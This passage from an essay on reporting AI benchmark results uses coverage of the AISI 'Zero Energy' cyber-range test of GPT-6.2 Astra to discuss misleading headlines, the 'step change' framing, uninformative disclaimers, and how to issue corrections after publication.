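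Some headlines gave a time instead of the conditions. Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) both used the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost $168. The plural "models" in the Euronews headline is also misleading, because GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. Constantin's summary line adds that the model succeeded in all 12 runs with safeguards off, which is better, but a reader could still combine it with the headline and think every run took five hours.

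Chen's article contrasts the five hours with the five months that experts spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out about similar coverage, this compares passing a test with building it. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same network, and an announcement should include that kind of baseline.

### Was it a "step change"?

The NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title makes a broader claim than AISI's, about AI in general and how fast it is improving. But even steady improvement could produce a jump from no successes to success in every completed run, because Zero Energy is a single long task that a model either completes or doesn't.

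Irregular also tested both models. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Easy challenges was 63%, compared with 14% for Sol, and its average on a separate set of multi-stage attacks was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%. These gains are large, but smaller than a jump from zero to 100%. Irregular's tests differ from AISI's, so they can't show how close Sol came to completing Zero Energy.

When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range in April, it reported that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A writer could truthfully describe this as a 30% success rate or as 69% of the steps completed, so a claim about it should include both numbers. A count of completed steps for Sol would help readers judge whether "step change" describes the models' abilities or only their pass rate. Even if the improvement was gradual, the practical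 change for a company with a network like Zero Energy was large.

### When qualifiers stop helping

Many announcements include a line such as "benchmarks may not reflect real-world performance". This is true of every benchmark, so it doesn't help anyone tell a strong result from a weak one. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{disclaimer})}{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{disclaimer})}=\frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{strong})}\times\frac{P(\text{disclaimer}\mid\text{weak})}{P(\text{disclaimer}\mid\text{strong})}$$

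Here "weak" and "strong" refer to the evidence behind the claim. If a company adds the disclaimer to every result, the last fraction is 1, and the disclaimer should not change a reader's confidence. A useful qualifier identifies the condition and, where possible, whether it made the score too high or too low. An example is "No security team was watching, which probably made the task easier."

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That holds for what the models can do in the same simulation, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human helper might well have improved their performance. But the description is easy to apply too widely. The results don't set a floor for the models' success against real companies, where a security team might have stopped them.

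Too many qualifiers can also hide a strong result. Zorz lists at least seven conditions, including software that lacked the latest updates and a Windows security feature that AISI turned off because it worked badly in the simulation. If a writer put them all in the first paragraph, many readers would think the test was too artificial to matter. The NCSC drew a very different conclusion. Chen reports that its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought the latest models could quite possibly break into some British organisations' networks, given the level of security the NCSC usually sees. The NCSC also advised organisations to redo risk assessments from 2025 or earlier. The missing Windows feature changes little for a firm whose defences are weaker than Zero Energy's.

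A researcher should state the result together with its most important conditions, and put the other conditions in a section that readers can easily find. That section should include conditions that may have lowered the models' performance, such as the lack of internet access in AISI's test. A writer who lists only the reasons a result might be too high is underclaiming, even if every reason is true.

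The most serious objection to caveats is that a company can publish a headline it knows people will misread, then point to the caveat further down when someone complains. A writer can check for this by reading the two together. If the caveat contradicts the headline, the headline has to change. "GPT-6.2 Astra can hack any company" would be false even with a perfect list of conditions underneath. AISI's own headline passes because AISI claims only that the models solved a named range. Readers who don't know what a cyber range is may still miss that it was a simulation.

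The trial with British press offices found no sign that qualifying claims reduced attention to health news, though a company may still worry about losing attention to a rival that doesn't qualify its claims. A narrow claim can also be startling, as in "Took control of a hardened simulated network in all 12 runs."

### Correcting a claim after publication

Testers will still find faulty answer keys and setup mistakes after they publish. Whether to issue a correction depends on whether the new fact would change a reader's conclusion. An error that changes which model is ahead needs a correction at the top of the announcement, while a misprinted temperature setting needs only a dated note in the appendix.

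Suppose the developer of Model B discovers that 40 answers in its tax test's key were wrong. With the key fixed, the invented lead of 3.5 points shrinks to 2.1. A full correction would read:

> Correction, 12 January 2027: The answer key contained 40 errors. Model B's lead at the highest reasoning settings is 2.1 points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.7), not 3.5 (0.8 to 6.2) as first reported. The test no longer shows that Model B is better than Model C. We have changed the headline to match.

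A correction note keeps the old number visible, so anyone who has quoted it can recognise it and see why it changed. Without one, readers have to compare archived copies, as Forlini did with OpenAI's Astra page. Deleting a claim, as Kevin Weil did with his post about Erdős problems, does not correct it for people who have seen it.

Corrections also have to reach the places where people repeated the claim. The developer can write to reporters who covered the result, ask leaderboards to update their entries, and correct its own later documents. If the error made a rival look worse, the developer should tell that rival too.

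When newer models overtake a published result, a dated note with a link to the newer result is enough. The old result is not an error, and rewriting it would falsify the record. A note is also enough when a better test changes how an older test's result is interpreted. If the Astra models fail to get into the next version of Zero Energy from outside, AISI should add that to its December announcement, since people will keep citing the 12 successes.
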